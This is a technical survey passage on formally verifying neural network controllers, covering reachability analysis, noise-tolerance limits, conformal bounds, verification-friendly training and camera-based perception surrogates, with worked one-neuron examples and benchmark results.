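A safety proof over N steps doesn't cover step N + 1, but an invariant set can extend the proof to all future steps. A set is invariant if the system, once in it, stays in it for any noise within the assumed limits. If an invariant set contains all the starting states and misses the avoid set, the system is always safe. This argument requires the plant, the noise limits and the avoid set to stay the same over time.

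Forward analysis gives a guarantee for all future steps if the outer bound after k steps lies inside the starting set, because each further block of k steps then stays within the sets already computed. In the noisy one-neuron loop, treating the neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately gives the exact reachable set after one step, −1 to 2. This lies inside the starting interval, −1 to 3, so the state can never reach −2. The looser bound, −1.67 to 2, extends below the starting interval, so it doesn't give this guarantee.

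Backward analysis has a matching test. Rober and colleagues prove that if the outer set for one backward step lies inside the avoid set, the sets for all earlier times also lie inside it, so no state outside the avoid set can ever enter it. The quadrotor passed this test, so they needed only one of the six backward steps they had planned. The one-neuron loop also passes, because its state can be at or below −2 after a step only if it was already at or below −2 before it.

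The same idea applies to goals. The interval from −1 to 1 equals its own one-step "must" set, so once the one-neuron loop's state enters the interval, it stays there under any permitted noise.

An analyst can also propose an invariant set and check it with a single one-step calculation. Lyapunov and barrier methods search for a function whose level sets provide one, but FABRIC notes that such functions are often hard to compute.

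A longer guarantee depends more on the plant model. Suppose the real one-neuron plant multiplies the state by 1.05 at each step before subtracting the control, while the model leaves the state unchanged before subtracting it. From −1, the real state reaches about −1.10 after two steps, so the two-step conclusion still holds. But the neuron stays off, so the state keeps moving away from zero and passes −2 at the 15th step.

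## How much observation noise a controller tolerates

A safety check covers only one set of noise limits, but an engineer choosing a sensor usually needs to know the largest error at which the controller is still safe. Reachability analysis can find the largest error for which a safety proof succeeds, and a search for failures can find the smallest error that causes one.

### Bisecting the noise limit

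Suppose each reading has an error of at most r. A system that is safe for one value of r is also safe for every smaller value, because lowering the limit only rules out error sequences. The analyst can therefore start with a value that passes the check and one that fails it, test the value halfway between, keep the half in which the result changes, and repeat. Each test is a complete reachability analysis, which takes 0.11 seconds for the quadrotor. At that speed, ten tests take about a second and narrow the interval by a factor of about 1,000.

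In the one-neuron loop, the next state is x − 0.5 ReLU(x + v), with x between −1 and 3. Suppose the state must stay above −1.5 after one step. With v between −r and r, the observation lies between −1 − r and 3 + r, so the upper line has slope (3 + r)/(4 + 2r). The lowest next state comes from x = −1 and v = r, which gives the bound

−1 − r(3 + r)/(4 + 2r).

This stays above −1.5 as long as r² + 2r < 2, which means r < √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73. Bisection finds the same limit without the algebra. Starting from r = 0, which passes, and r = 2, which fails, seven tests narrow the limit to between 0.719 and 0.734.

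The true limit is 2. From x = −1, an error of r gives a reading of r − 1, so the neuron stays off until r exceeds 1. The next state reaches −1.5 only at r = 2. The certified limit is lower because the lines are loose, so a better analysis can raise it without changing the controller.

| Analysis | Certified limit | True limit |
|---|---|---|
| One step, whole starting interval | 0.73 | 2 |
| One step, starting interval cut at zero | 1.37 | 2 |
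| One step, neuron's "on" and "off" cases separate | 2 | 2 |
| Two steps, whole starting interval | 0.40 | 1.67 |

The true limit also depends on how long the system runs. A constant observation error of r pushes the state towards −r, so the limit falls with every extra step and approaches 1.5.

The computed bound doesn't always loosen as r grows, because the area rule can switch a neuron's slope. Bisection may therefore stop below the largest provable limit, but the limit it returns is still sound.

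With several sensors, the analyst can fix the ratio between their errors and bisect on a common factor that scales them all. Testing the sensors one at a time shows which reading matters most, but the limits found this way may not hold when several sensors are noisy at once. For example, a car that brakes safely with either a poor distance sensor or a poor speed sensor alone may not brake safely with both.

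Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, used bisection on a cart that balances a pole, with errors in the measured pole angle. Their check covers unlimited time by looking for an invariant range of readings. It starts with a guessed range, bounds the network's output over it, and computes the readings that those controls and the noise could ever produce. If any fall outside the range, the algorithm enlarges the guess and repeats. The cart-pole system is unstable on its own, so they first separate out a stabilising linear part of the controller and bound only the remainder.

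For a permitted pole angle of 0.7 degrees, they certified errors of up to 0.074 degrees, 5.3 times the limit certified by an older method that uses only a bound on how steeply the network responds. They built harmful error sequences by choosing the sign of each error so that the effects on the final angle add up. With errors of 0.07 degrees, one such sequence tilted the pole by 0.44 degrees. In a random simulation of a million steps with errors of the same size, the tilt never exceeded 0.073 degrees, because random errors seldom excite the loop's resonance. The worst tilt for this error size therefore lies between 0.44 and 0.7 degrees, at least for the linearised cart they analysed.

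Searching for a counterexample first can also speed up the bisection. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) does this for each candidate before calling α,β-CROWN, although it bisects on the size of a verified region instead of a noise limit.

### Finding the least noise that causes a failure

*Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for finding the unsafe trajectory that needs the least observation noise. The method applies to controllers that choose from a short list of actions, such as "turn left" and "turn right".

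From a given starting state, the possible trajectories form a tree with one branch per action at each step. The network takes one branch when its readings are exact. For each other branch, a network verifier and a binary search find the smallest error that would make the network choose it. A trajectory's noise is the largest error it needs at any step. If one route to a collision needs errors of 0.2% and then 0.9%, and another needs 0.4% and then 0.5%, the second needs less noise (0.5% rather than 0.9%).

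The algorithm always extends the branch that needs the least noise so far. By the time it reaches an unsafe state, it has already explored every trajectory that needs less, so no smaller amount of noise can cause a failure from that starting state. If the search stops early, the noise level reached so far is still a proven safe limit. The search can also run backwards from a collision, which suits systems with far more safe states than unsafe ones.

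They tested four systems, measuring each error as a share of the full range of the variable.

| System | Task | Actions | Least noise found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Land between two markers | 4 | 0.1% |
| ACAS Xu | Avoid another aircraft | 5 | 0.6% |
| Cart Pole | Balance a pole | 2 | 1.6% |
| Dubins Rejoin | Fly in formation without hitting the leader | 16 | 7.2% |

The abstract of *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* reports failures with deviations under 1% of the sensor range, but the paper's results support this only for the lander and the collision-avoidance system (ACAS Xu), not for the other two systems. The percentages are also hard to compare across systems. For ACAS Xu, 0.6% means about 385 feet in distance and about 2.3 degrees in each angle, because the distance range extends to 60,760 feet. The lander's controller crashed from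 many starting states even without noise.

Every failure involved errors at more than one step. Most of the unsafe trajectories for ACAS Xu and Dubins Rejoin needed errors in more than 75% of their steps, while most of those for the other two needed them in fewer than half. ACAS Xu was most sensitive to errors in the bearing to the other aircraft, and an error of about 5 degrees in that input alone was enough to cause a collision.

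The guarantee covers one starting state, or one collision state when the search runs backwards, and a limited number of steps (15 for the cart-pole). To cover a whole set of starts, Krish and colleagues ran the search from many of them and used Bayesian optimisation to choose where to look next. This can miss the worst start. On ACAS Xu, it sometimes settled on 0.65% when the smallest value on their grid was 0.63%. The number of branches also grows quickly with the number of actions and steps.

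Because a controller with continuous outputs has infinitely many branches, Krish and colleagues rounded the Dubins Rejoin controls to 16 combinations. When they replayed the harmful readings on the original continuous controller, the aircraft came closer together but never collided, so the 7.2% applies only to the rounded controller.

### Reading the two figures together

A controller's true noise tolerance lies between the largest noise level certified as safe and the smallest one found to cause a violation. The result is inconclusive for noise levels between the two. In the one-neuron loop at r = 1, for example, the bound of −1.67 fails the check, but no simulation can produce a violation.

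A wide gap can come from loose bounds, from a weak search for failures, or from both. In the one-neuron loop, loose bounds cause the gap, so buying a better sensor before splitting the neuron would be a mistake. On the cart-pole, three published attack methods first caused a failure at errors of 1.65%, 13.2% and 14.7%, while the true minimum for the same starts was 1.6%. Someone who searched with only the last two methods would have overestimated the tolerance at least eightfold.

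For small errors, the certified and harmful levels found by Wang, Weng and Daniel coincide, so the amount of noise the controller tolerates is known almost exactly. The two levels diverge as the errors grow and the network's response becomes less linear. For a single starting state and discrete actions, the tree search leaves no gap between them beyond the tolerance of its binary search, which was 0.01% of each variable's range.

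### Cutting Gaussian noise to a box

Both figures assume that errors are bounded and that the worst sequence of errors within that bound could occur. With Gaussian noise, allowing every possible disturbance often makes the reachable set unbounded, as *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) points out.

The simplest remedy, which Everett suggests, is to use a confidence interval for each error. For the quadrotor, 12 steps with six readings each give 72 errors. By a union bound, the probability that any error falls outside its interval is at most 1% if the probability for each error is at most 0.01/72, or about 0.00014. For a Gaussian error, this requires an interval of 3.81 standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the bounds pass the check with these intervals, the system meets its specification with probability at least 99% from every allowed starting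 state.

Everett and colleagues assumed sensor errors within ±0.001 for the quadrotor. By this calculation, their bounds would also cover Gaussian sensor errors with a standard deviation of up to about 0.00026, with 99% confidence. If the process noise on the six state coordinates were Gaussian too, there would be 144 errors to cover, and the intervals would have to extend to ±3.98 standard deviations.

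Longer runs don't widen the interval much, because Gaussian tails fall so quickly. A run of 1,200 steps needs 4.8 standard deviations instead of 3.8. The union bound doesn't require the errors to be independent, but the interval it gives depends heavily on the shape of the tails. If the analyst knows only the mean and standard deviation, Chebyshev's inequality gives an interval of 85 standard deviations for the same 72 errors, which is too wide to be useful for most controllers.

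*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) addresses uncertainty about the distribution itself. It limits the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes, under the least favourable distribution. Some outcomes can still lie outside the resulting sets, as samples from a long-tailed t-distribution did in its closed-loop example.

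The box method can be extremely pessimistic. For one step of the one-neuron loop, 99% confidence requires covering errors of up to 2.58 standard deviations, so the certified limit of 0.73 allows a standard deviation of 0.28. But the state can reach −1.5 only if the error is at least 2, which is about seven standard deviations. The probability of failure is therefore about 10⁻¹², while the method guarantees only that it is below 1%.

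A second source of pessimism over many steps is that worst-case analysis ignores how independent errors mostly cancel. Suppose 12 independent errors with standard deviation 1 add up. Intervals of ±3.34 contain all of them with 99% probability, and a worst-case analysis of those intervals bounds the total by ±40. The actual total stays within ±8.9 with the same probability.

### Probabilistic and conformal reachable sets

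Stochastic reachability uses this cancellation. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) first uses an ordinary reachability method to bound the system without its random noise. It then bounds how far a noisy trajectory is likely to stray from its noise-free counterpart and enlarges the set by that distance. This works for sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian. The bound on the distance is exact for linear systems. For noisy readings, the analyst would also have to limit how steeply the network responds, because errors in the readings reach the state only through the network.

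Another approach calculates a probability of failure directly. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses a network verifier to find which commands an aircraft collision-avoidance network might issue. It combines these commands with a probabilistic model of the aircraft's motion in a Markov decision process (a standard model of repeated choices with random outcomes) to obtain a guarantee on the closed loop.

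Conformal methods need only recorded or simulated runs, not the plant's equations or the noise distribution. Suppose an analyst has predicted a sequence of sets and holds back 999 runs for testing. The analyst measures how far each run leaves the predicted sets, then enlarges the sets by the 990th smallest distance. A new run drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of distances, so it stays inside the enlarged sets with probability at least 99%. A level of 99.99% requires at least 9,999 held-back runs. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) uses a similar method. It trains small networks to imitate the system, computes their reachable sets and enlarges these with boxes. One test covered a hovering quadcopter for 100 steps at the 99.99% level.

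| Method | What the analyst must know | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise limits | The plant and the limits | Every start and every error sequence |
| Gaussian noise cut to a box | The plant and the tails of each error | Every start, with a chosen probability over the noise |
| Stochastic reachability | The plant and the type of noise | Every start, with a chosen probability over the noise |
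| Conformal sets | Runs drawn like future ones | A new run of the same kind, with a chosen probability |

The conformal guarantee averages over starting states as well as noise, so it can hold at 99% even if one rare starting state always leads to a crash. It also fails if future runs differ from the recorded ones, for example because a sensor has drifted. A constant bias invalidates a stochastic calculation that assumes independent errors with zero mean. The worst-case bounds still hold with a drifted sensor or a constant bias, as long as the errors stay within their limits.

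### Training for a higher limit

In 2021, Everett and colleagues listed designing provably robust controllers as an open challenge. Training can raise the certified noise limit by making the controller less sensitive to errors or its behaviour easier to bound.

If the controller's output in the one-neuron loop were halved, the next state would be x − 0.25 ReLU(x + v). The certified noise limit for one step would rise from 0.73 to 1.56, and the true limit from 2 to 3. But with exact readings, a positive state would shrink by only a quarter at each step instead of a half.

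In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) trained controllers on sets of readings. They started from a standard algorithm with two networks, an actor that chooses the control and a critic that estimates the long-term reward. At each step, their method surrounds the observed state with a box of possible readings and encloses all the actor's responses in a zonotope. It adjusts the centre of this set to increase the reward, as in ordinary training, and adds a penalty based on the logarithm of the set's width, which pulls the outer points towards the centre. The actor therefore learns to respond similarly to all the readings in the box.

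The resulting controllers could be verified for observation errors up to nine times as large as controllers trained with the other methods compared. One of those methods was adversarial training, which feeds the network individual harmful readings during training. It helped against the attacks used in training, but gave no better verified performance than standard training.

As in the 2026 competition, CORA verified a controller trained on sets much faster than an ordinary one. Other tools benefited too, including some that don't use zonotopes. These are the times for a robot navigating around an obstacle:

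| Tool | Standard training (seconds) | Set-based training (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 | 2.0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 | 20.7 |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 4.5 |
| NNV | Not verified | 1,903 |

Training took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as standard training when only the actor used sets, and four to five times as long, with much more memory, when the critic used them too. The actor-only version was the most robust to large errors but also the most cautious, and its one-dimensional quadrotor reached the goal later. With small errors or none, it could do worse than a standard controller. Training doesn't provide a proof of how a controller will behave, so Wendl and colleagues still verify each one afterwards. For a hopping robot whose dynamics the verification tools couldn't handle, they could only show that the controller resisted simulated attacks better.

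Set-based training penalises the spread of the network's response to one box of readings. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, instead run the whole reachability calculation at every training iteration, using CROWN to bound the system's states over the full run. The training loss is lower when the resulting sets are close to the goal, clear of obstacles and small in volume. CROWN's bounds are differentiable, so training can adjust the network's weights to improve all three at once.

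Training can tighten the bounds even when it hardly changes the system's behaviour. They trained two controllers for a wheeled vehicle, one with a heavy penalty on the volume of the computed sets and one with a light penalty. In simulation, the two vehicles followed nearly the same paths, but the heavy penalty gave much tighter sets. Another term in the loss is meant to make the sets stop moving near the goal. With it, they trained a controller whose set at step 23 lay inside its set at step 22, which proves that the vehicle stays in the step-22 set from then on.

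Chaudhury and colleagues give their controllers the exact state, so their experiments don't measure noise tolerance. The same calculation could include an observation error v as an additional input, and the loss would then penalise its effect on every later reachable set. Training took 20,000 iterations for one vehicle and 3,000 for a six-dimensional quadrotor, and each iteration included a 20-step or 24-step analysis. On a small oscillator, the method took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds for an earlier method that estimated gradients numerically.

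In May 2026, Shen and Chou extended this kind of training to continuous time in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. Their tool, DiffReach, combines Taylor models of the plant with CROWN bounds on the network and runs on a graphics processor. The training loss includes the total width of the reachable sets. Long runs can produce enormous sets early in training, so the method begins with a single step and gradually lengthens the run. This training made the sets substantially tighter and only slightly reduced accuracy or tracking performance.

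Computation time is less of an obstacle than it was. DiffReach bounded 100 steps of a system of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state coordinates in 0.2 seconds. Long runs of the continuous-time controllers are still difficult to bound. When Shen and Chou analysed a quadrotor over five times the original horizon, 42% of the test runs produced sets of infinite volume. Splitting the ranges of roll, pitch and yaw reduced this to 24%.

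Their uncertainty is also only in the starting state, where it represents errors in sensing and modelling. New sensor errors at every step are harder to analyse, and a controller trained this way would need a separate analysis of that case before anyone could state its certified limit.

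## Cameras and other sensors whose errors depend on the state

The bounds so far use the same noise limits in every state. This suits a range sensor whose error never exceeds 0.4 metres, but it suits a camera poorly, because images may blur at high speed and a low sun can hide a lane marking that is clear at noon.

Separate limits on each pixel can be too tight to cover realistic changes in an image, or so loose that they allow unrealistic ones. Suppose an image has 8 × 16 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and dusk darkens every pixel by 0.2. A box that allows each pixel to change by 0.1 leaves out the dusk image, so a proof based on it doesn't cover dusk. Raising the limit to 0.2 includes the dusk image, but also every pattern in which some pixels brighten while others darken by up to that amount, and the box has 2¹²⁸ corners. Movement requires even looser limits, because when a white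 line shifts by one pixel, some pixels change from black to white and the box has to allow them any brightness. The box then includes images with no line at all, or with two.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) points out that an exact specification would have to define every set of pixel values that looks like a runway. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) similarly objects that separate limits on each pixel ignore the fact that many real visual effects depend on only a few quantities.

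Analysts have two main remedies. If the controller first estimates the state from the image, they can bound the error of that estimate separately in each part of the state space. Alternatively, they can replace the camera with a perception surrogate, a model that generates the images possible in a given state, and bound the reachable set of the surrogate, network and plant together.

### Error limits for each region

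In many vision-based systems, a perception network estimates a few quantities, such as a car's distance from the lane centre, and a separate controller uses the estimates. The camera and the perception network then act as a single sensor with a low-dimensional reading. The error v in this reading lies in a box V(x) that depends on the state x.

The one-step bound needs only a small change. The analyst cuts the current set into regions, bounds the next state for each region using that region's error limits, and takes the union. In the one-neuron loop, the next state is x − 0.5 ReLU(x + v), with x between −1 and 3. Suppose the error v can reach ±1 when x is above 1, but only ±0.2 when x is below 1. A fixed box has to allow errors of ±1 everywhere, which gives a lower bound of −1.67 on the next state, or −1.5 if the analyst cuts the interval at 1. Using the smaller error limit below 1 raises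 the bound to −1.10, close to the true minimum of −1.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) describes the possible estimates by a set M(x, e), where x is the state and e stands for conditions such as lighting and road type. If M always contains the real estimate, every step of the real system is also a possible step of the system that uses M, so a safety proof for the system that uses M also covers the real one.

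They build M from both data and the safety requirement. In each region, linear regression predicts the network's estimate from the true value, which captures any consistent bias. An optimiser then finds the distance from this prediction to the nearest estimate that would make the controller violate the requirement. M is a ball around the prediction with a radius slightly smaller than that distance, so the system that uses M is safe by construction. However, the real estimates may fall outside the ball.

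This was tested on a simulated lane-keeping car, with at least 300 training images per region, three types of road, and both day and dawn light. In the finest of the three divisions, more than 90% of the estimates fell inside the ball in several regions. Very few did near the lane centre, because the tracking error was never allowed to grow and a car that is almost perfectly centred has almost no room for error.

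A simpler controller shows the effect. Suppose the car's offset from the centre is d and its next offset is d − 0.5z, where z is the estimate of d. At d = 1 metre, the offset doesn't grow as long as z is between 0 and 4 metres, so the estimate can be off by up to 1 metre in either direction. This margin shrinks to 0.1 metres at d = 0.1 and to zero at d = 0. If the car only had to stay within 2 metres of the centre, the margin at d = 0 would be 4 metres.

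Later work calls such a set a perception contract. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane.

### Error limits from recorded runs

The error limits can also come from recorded runs of the system. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies conformal prediction to each region separately. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to regions in several dimensions.

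For each run, they record the largest perception error in each region. A high quantile of the values for region i bounds a new run's error there, except with a small probability αᵢ. As with Gaussian noise cut to a box, worst-case analysis with these bounds gives sets that contain the whole run with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the sum of the αᵢ.

More regions allow tighter limits but use more of the probability budget. With 999 recorded runs, the smallest possible αᵢ is 0.1%, so a total of 1% covers at most ten regions. Geng, Waite and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to choose the regions and divide the budget between them. When a reachable set overlaps several regions, the analysis has to follow each part separately, so they merge parts that become similar. Their reachable sets were significantly smaller than those from limits that vary only with time, for a simulated car climbing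 a hill and for a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner.

### Hamilton–Jacobi analysis

Polytopes and boxes add error each time they enclose a set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead computes a value V(x, t) for every point x on a grid of states. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the failure set, negative inside it. V(x, t) is the smallest l that the system reaches between time t and the final time T if it is at x at time t and the errors are the worst possible. If V(x, 0) is positive, a system that starts at x stays out of the failure set through time T.

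Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply this to a fixed controller π that receives the estimate x + e. Without process noise, the value satisfies

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

H = min over e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e)),

where f gives the state's rate of change. H describes how the worst error changes the value as the state moves. The solver starts at time T and works backwards.

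The worst error is easy to find for a simple controller. The first example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, which fails if it moves 10 metres or more from the runway's centreline. Its turning rate steadily increases or decreases as each estimate increases, so the worst errors are always at their limits, as in the facet calculation. For a neural network, α,β-CROWN bounds the control at each grid point. These bounds are conservative, but each grid point has its own range of controls, so the method largely preserves the control's dependence on the state.

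The aircraft's error limits came from images made in a flight simulator. With limits that covered 99.68% of the observed errors, the aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds when it started on the centreline. With limits that covered 99.7%, the original controller failed, but some controllers with different gains remained safe. If the limits hold for each new image with probability 99.68%, a union bound shows that they hold for all of 20 images with probability at least 93.6%, but it gives no guarantee for 313 or more.

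Their second example is a lunar rover that navigates by camera in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction while its headlights are off, and switching them on resets the error to zero. The error limits depend on time, but the time since the lights were last on could also be treated as a state coordinate. The analysis gives the longest time the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state. It also found many unsafe states that random simulation missed, even with 10,000 runs from each grid point.

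In a simpler rover test with fixed error limits, the set-based tool NNV produced unsafe regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large by volume as those from the Hamilton–Jacobi method, and the ratio grew with the time horizon. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the Hamilton–Jacobi method took under half a minute on a graphics processor. However, the Hamilton–Jacobi method solves its equation on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per coordinate, the grid has a million points in three dimensions and 10¹² for the six-dimensional quadrotor. The grid also introduces numerical error, so the computed boundary is a strict outer bound only if the analyst bounds that error.

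### Generating the images

Some controllers go directly from pixels to a control and produce no state estimate. A perception surrogate handles these as well. It is a function g(x, z) that takes the state x and a few extra inputs z, called latents, and returns an image. The latents account for differences between images of the same state. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with a small input, and CROWN can bound its output by lines in x and z. If Y_x and Y_z are the chosen slopes and G holds the constants, the facet bound becomes

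a x(t+1) ≤ a(A + B Y_x) x + a B Y_z z + a w + a(B G + c).

The latents replace the measurement noise. The pixels become hidden values inside the network, so they no longer need separate bounds.

Katz and colleagues introduced this approach for the taxiing aircraft. They trained a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, reduced to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels. In a cGAN, a generator learns to make images for a given state while a second network learns to distinguish them from the training images. Two latents represented differences such as whether a dash of the centreline was visible. The generator was hard to verify, so they trained a smaller ReLU network to copy it. They also narrowed the latents' range from ±1 to ±0.8, because values near the ends often produced unrealistic images.

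They divided the aircraft's position and heading into 128 × 128 cells and bounded the steering in each. For the generated images, the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting positions and headings. From anywhere within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading, it brings the aircraft close to the centre within 16 seconds and keeps it there.

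Their method first found the range of the steering and then applied the plant's equations, so it lost the link between state and control. Cai and colleagues kept this link by analysing the generator, controller and plant together, and they also unrolled two steps at a time. The joint analysis reduced the final reachable set for the taxiing aircraft from 661 cells to 383, and adding the unrolling reduced it to 240.

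A learned generator is unnecessary when the geometry of the scene is simple enough. Estornell and colleagues map states to images with geometric transformations that a verifier can bound soundly.

### World models with and without latents

A cGAN's latents have no direct physical meaning, so it is unclear how wide their ranges should be. With wide ranges, the cGAN can generate images that the camera would never produce. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the latents. Its surrogate is a world model (a model trained to reproduce what a sensor would record) that generates exactly one image for each state.

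Training gives more weight to pixels that affect the controller. To find them, the method covers small patches of each image and measures how much the control changes. A second loss term penalises differences between the controls for the real and generated images. If this term has too much weight, the model reproduces the controls well but generates poor images.

On four benchmarks, the reachable sets were 2 to 637 times smaller than with a cGAN, and the generated images were closer to the real ones. But the sets are smaller partly because the proof assumes one image per state, so it doesn't cover changes in lighting or weather.

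Even without latents, the generator and controller caused 67% to 78% of the excess in the bounds on average, and the plant caused the rest. This affects how the analyst should split the starting set. On a cart that balances a pole, the image shows the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds, though the cart's speed affects later images. Geng, Li and colleagues therefore simulate both halves that each possible cut would produce and choose the cut that makes the controls differ most between the halves. In 800 seconds, this left 8% of the starting set undecided, while halving every coordinate left 22%.

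Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, reintroduce latent variables, but as physical quantities. In their colour model of the braking car's camera, the only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof over this range covers a stated set of conditions, but not fog, rain or a different vehicle ahead.

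The state determines the layout of the image, and the latent variable rescales and shifts the brightness of whole layers of features. Each rescaling multiplies two uncertain quantities, and a verifier can bound their product with linear functions. For example, if a lighting factor between 0.5 and 1 multiplies a feature h between 0 and 2, the product lies between 0.5h and h.

The colour model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the earlier generator, and trains in about 30 seconds. It scored 0.823 for structural similarity on unseen simulator frames, compared with 0.489 for the earlier generator, on a measure where identical images score 1. The comparison somewhat favours the colour model, because it received the correct sun altitude for each frame while the earlier generator received only a middle setting of its latents.

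### The braking benchmark

The braking car's 10,000 cells cover starting distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second. The camera takes 20 images per second. Cai and colleagues used a greyscale cGAN with four latents. When they analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, even for an almost stationary car far from the obstacle, because they rounded the reachable set up to whole cells after each step. A car that had moved a centimetre or two could count as having moved 0.6 metres, and over many steps these errors extended the reachable set to the obstacle.

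Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. Another 3,868 cells, or 38.7%, remained undecided. Taking images less often made verification easier because it required fewer roundings. At five images per second, only 3.5% of cells were undecided, although the car drove slightly worse.

Akinwande and colleagues returned to the original 20 images per second and the same cGAN, and decided every cell. They first simulated each cell to look for collisions. On the remaining cells, they used one-step bounds, better slopes and splitting, then unrolling, and finally backward analysis from the obstacle.

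| Images and surrogate | Method | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, cGAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, same cGAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Backward analysis decided 3,774 of the verified greyscale cells, one-step bounds 2,208, and unrolling only three. The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had verified took less than 10 GPU-hours, so nearly all the computing time went on the cells they had left undecided.

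The plant's dynamics explain many of these results. The constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model differ from those in the printed formula used for the earlier examples. With these constants, the car slows by 2.53 metres per second squared without braking and by 7.93 with full braking. It therefore hits the obstacle from about 32% of the starting states even if it brakes fully from the start, and stops in time from about 39% without braking. The camera and controller affect whether it crashes only in the remaining 29% or so.

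So the earlier method failed to verify many states that are safe whatever the controller does. In the newer result, the verified cells cover 65% of the state space, which is close to the physical limit because no controller could be safe from more than about 68%. The falsified cells fail mostly because the system starts too fast and too close, not because the controller is faulty. A falsified cell may also contain some safe states.

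On colour images, the procedure decided 82% of the cells. Akinwande and colleagues had analysed only three of the undecided cells, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. They used a simpler perception network than the released one, whose attention layers are hard to bound. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours per network, they verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with an attention network of the released size. But the larger attention network estimated distance more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the simpler network.

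### When the light can change at every step

These analyses let the latents take new values at every step, so the colour surrogate could show a low sun in one image and an overhead sun 0.05 seconds later. The real sun moves by about 0.05 degrees during the longest run, which lasts 11.9 seconds, and each simulated drive in the training data had a single sun altitude.

As with a constant sensor bias, the proof covers steady light, but the bounds can be larger than steady light requires. Suppose the light causes an estimation error v between −1 and 1, and the next state is −0.5x − 0.5v. With steady light, the state settles within 1/3 of zero. If the error can switch sign at every step, the state's distance from zero can approach 1, so the long-run bound is three times as wide. In the one-neuron loop, a steady error is the worst case, so letting the error change does not widen the bound.

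The braking car is more like the one-neuron loop, because weaker braking makes a collision more likely at every step. Changing light worsens the worst case only if the sun altitude that gives the weakest braking varies with distance. In that case, a cell may be falsified only because of a flicker in the light that would never happen.

If the light stays steady during a run, the analyst could divide the altitude range into nine 10-degree bands and analyse the whole run separately for each band. The narrower bands would also tighten the linear bounds. Hsieh and colleagues similarly assume that conditions stay fixed during a run. A car driving under a bridge would violate this assumption, and the original analysis would cover that case only if the surrogate could also generate the shadow.

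### From the surrogate to the real camera

A proof that uses a surrogate covers only the images the surrogate can generate. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. Limits on the estimation error have the same problem, because a real image may produce an error outside them.

Katz and colleagues respond by measuring how well the generator covers the real images. For each training image, an optimiser finds the closest image that the generator can produce. This method identified a poor generator that had left out parts of the runway's centreline. But a small difference in pixels can cause a large difference in steering, and the training images may not represent those the aircraft's camera will capture.

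A more direct approach compares the controls. If the control for a real image always differs by at most ε from a control that the surrogate allows in the same state, then moving each facet outwards by ε|aB|, where |aB| is the sum of the absolute entries of aB, makes the bound cover the real camera too. However, ε is hard to establish. In the braking test of Geng, Li and colleagues, the average difference was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest could be much greater. With a typical brake setting, a constant difference of 0.025 would change the car's speed by nearly 0.5 metres per second over 20 steps. They leave a statistical bound on the gap between the two systems to future work.

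Conformal bounds on the estimation error provide this kind of guarantee, but only for new runs that resemble the recorded ones. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a separate stage that checks the guarantees against data from the setting where the system will operate.

Engineers can also state the conditions that the proof needs and test them. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) use data and the safety requirement to find the states and conditions in which an aircraft can land safely by camera. They found that a low sun could make the landing unsafe. An operator could then rule out such landings or switch to another sensor.

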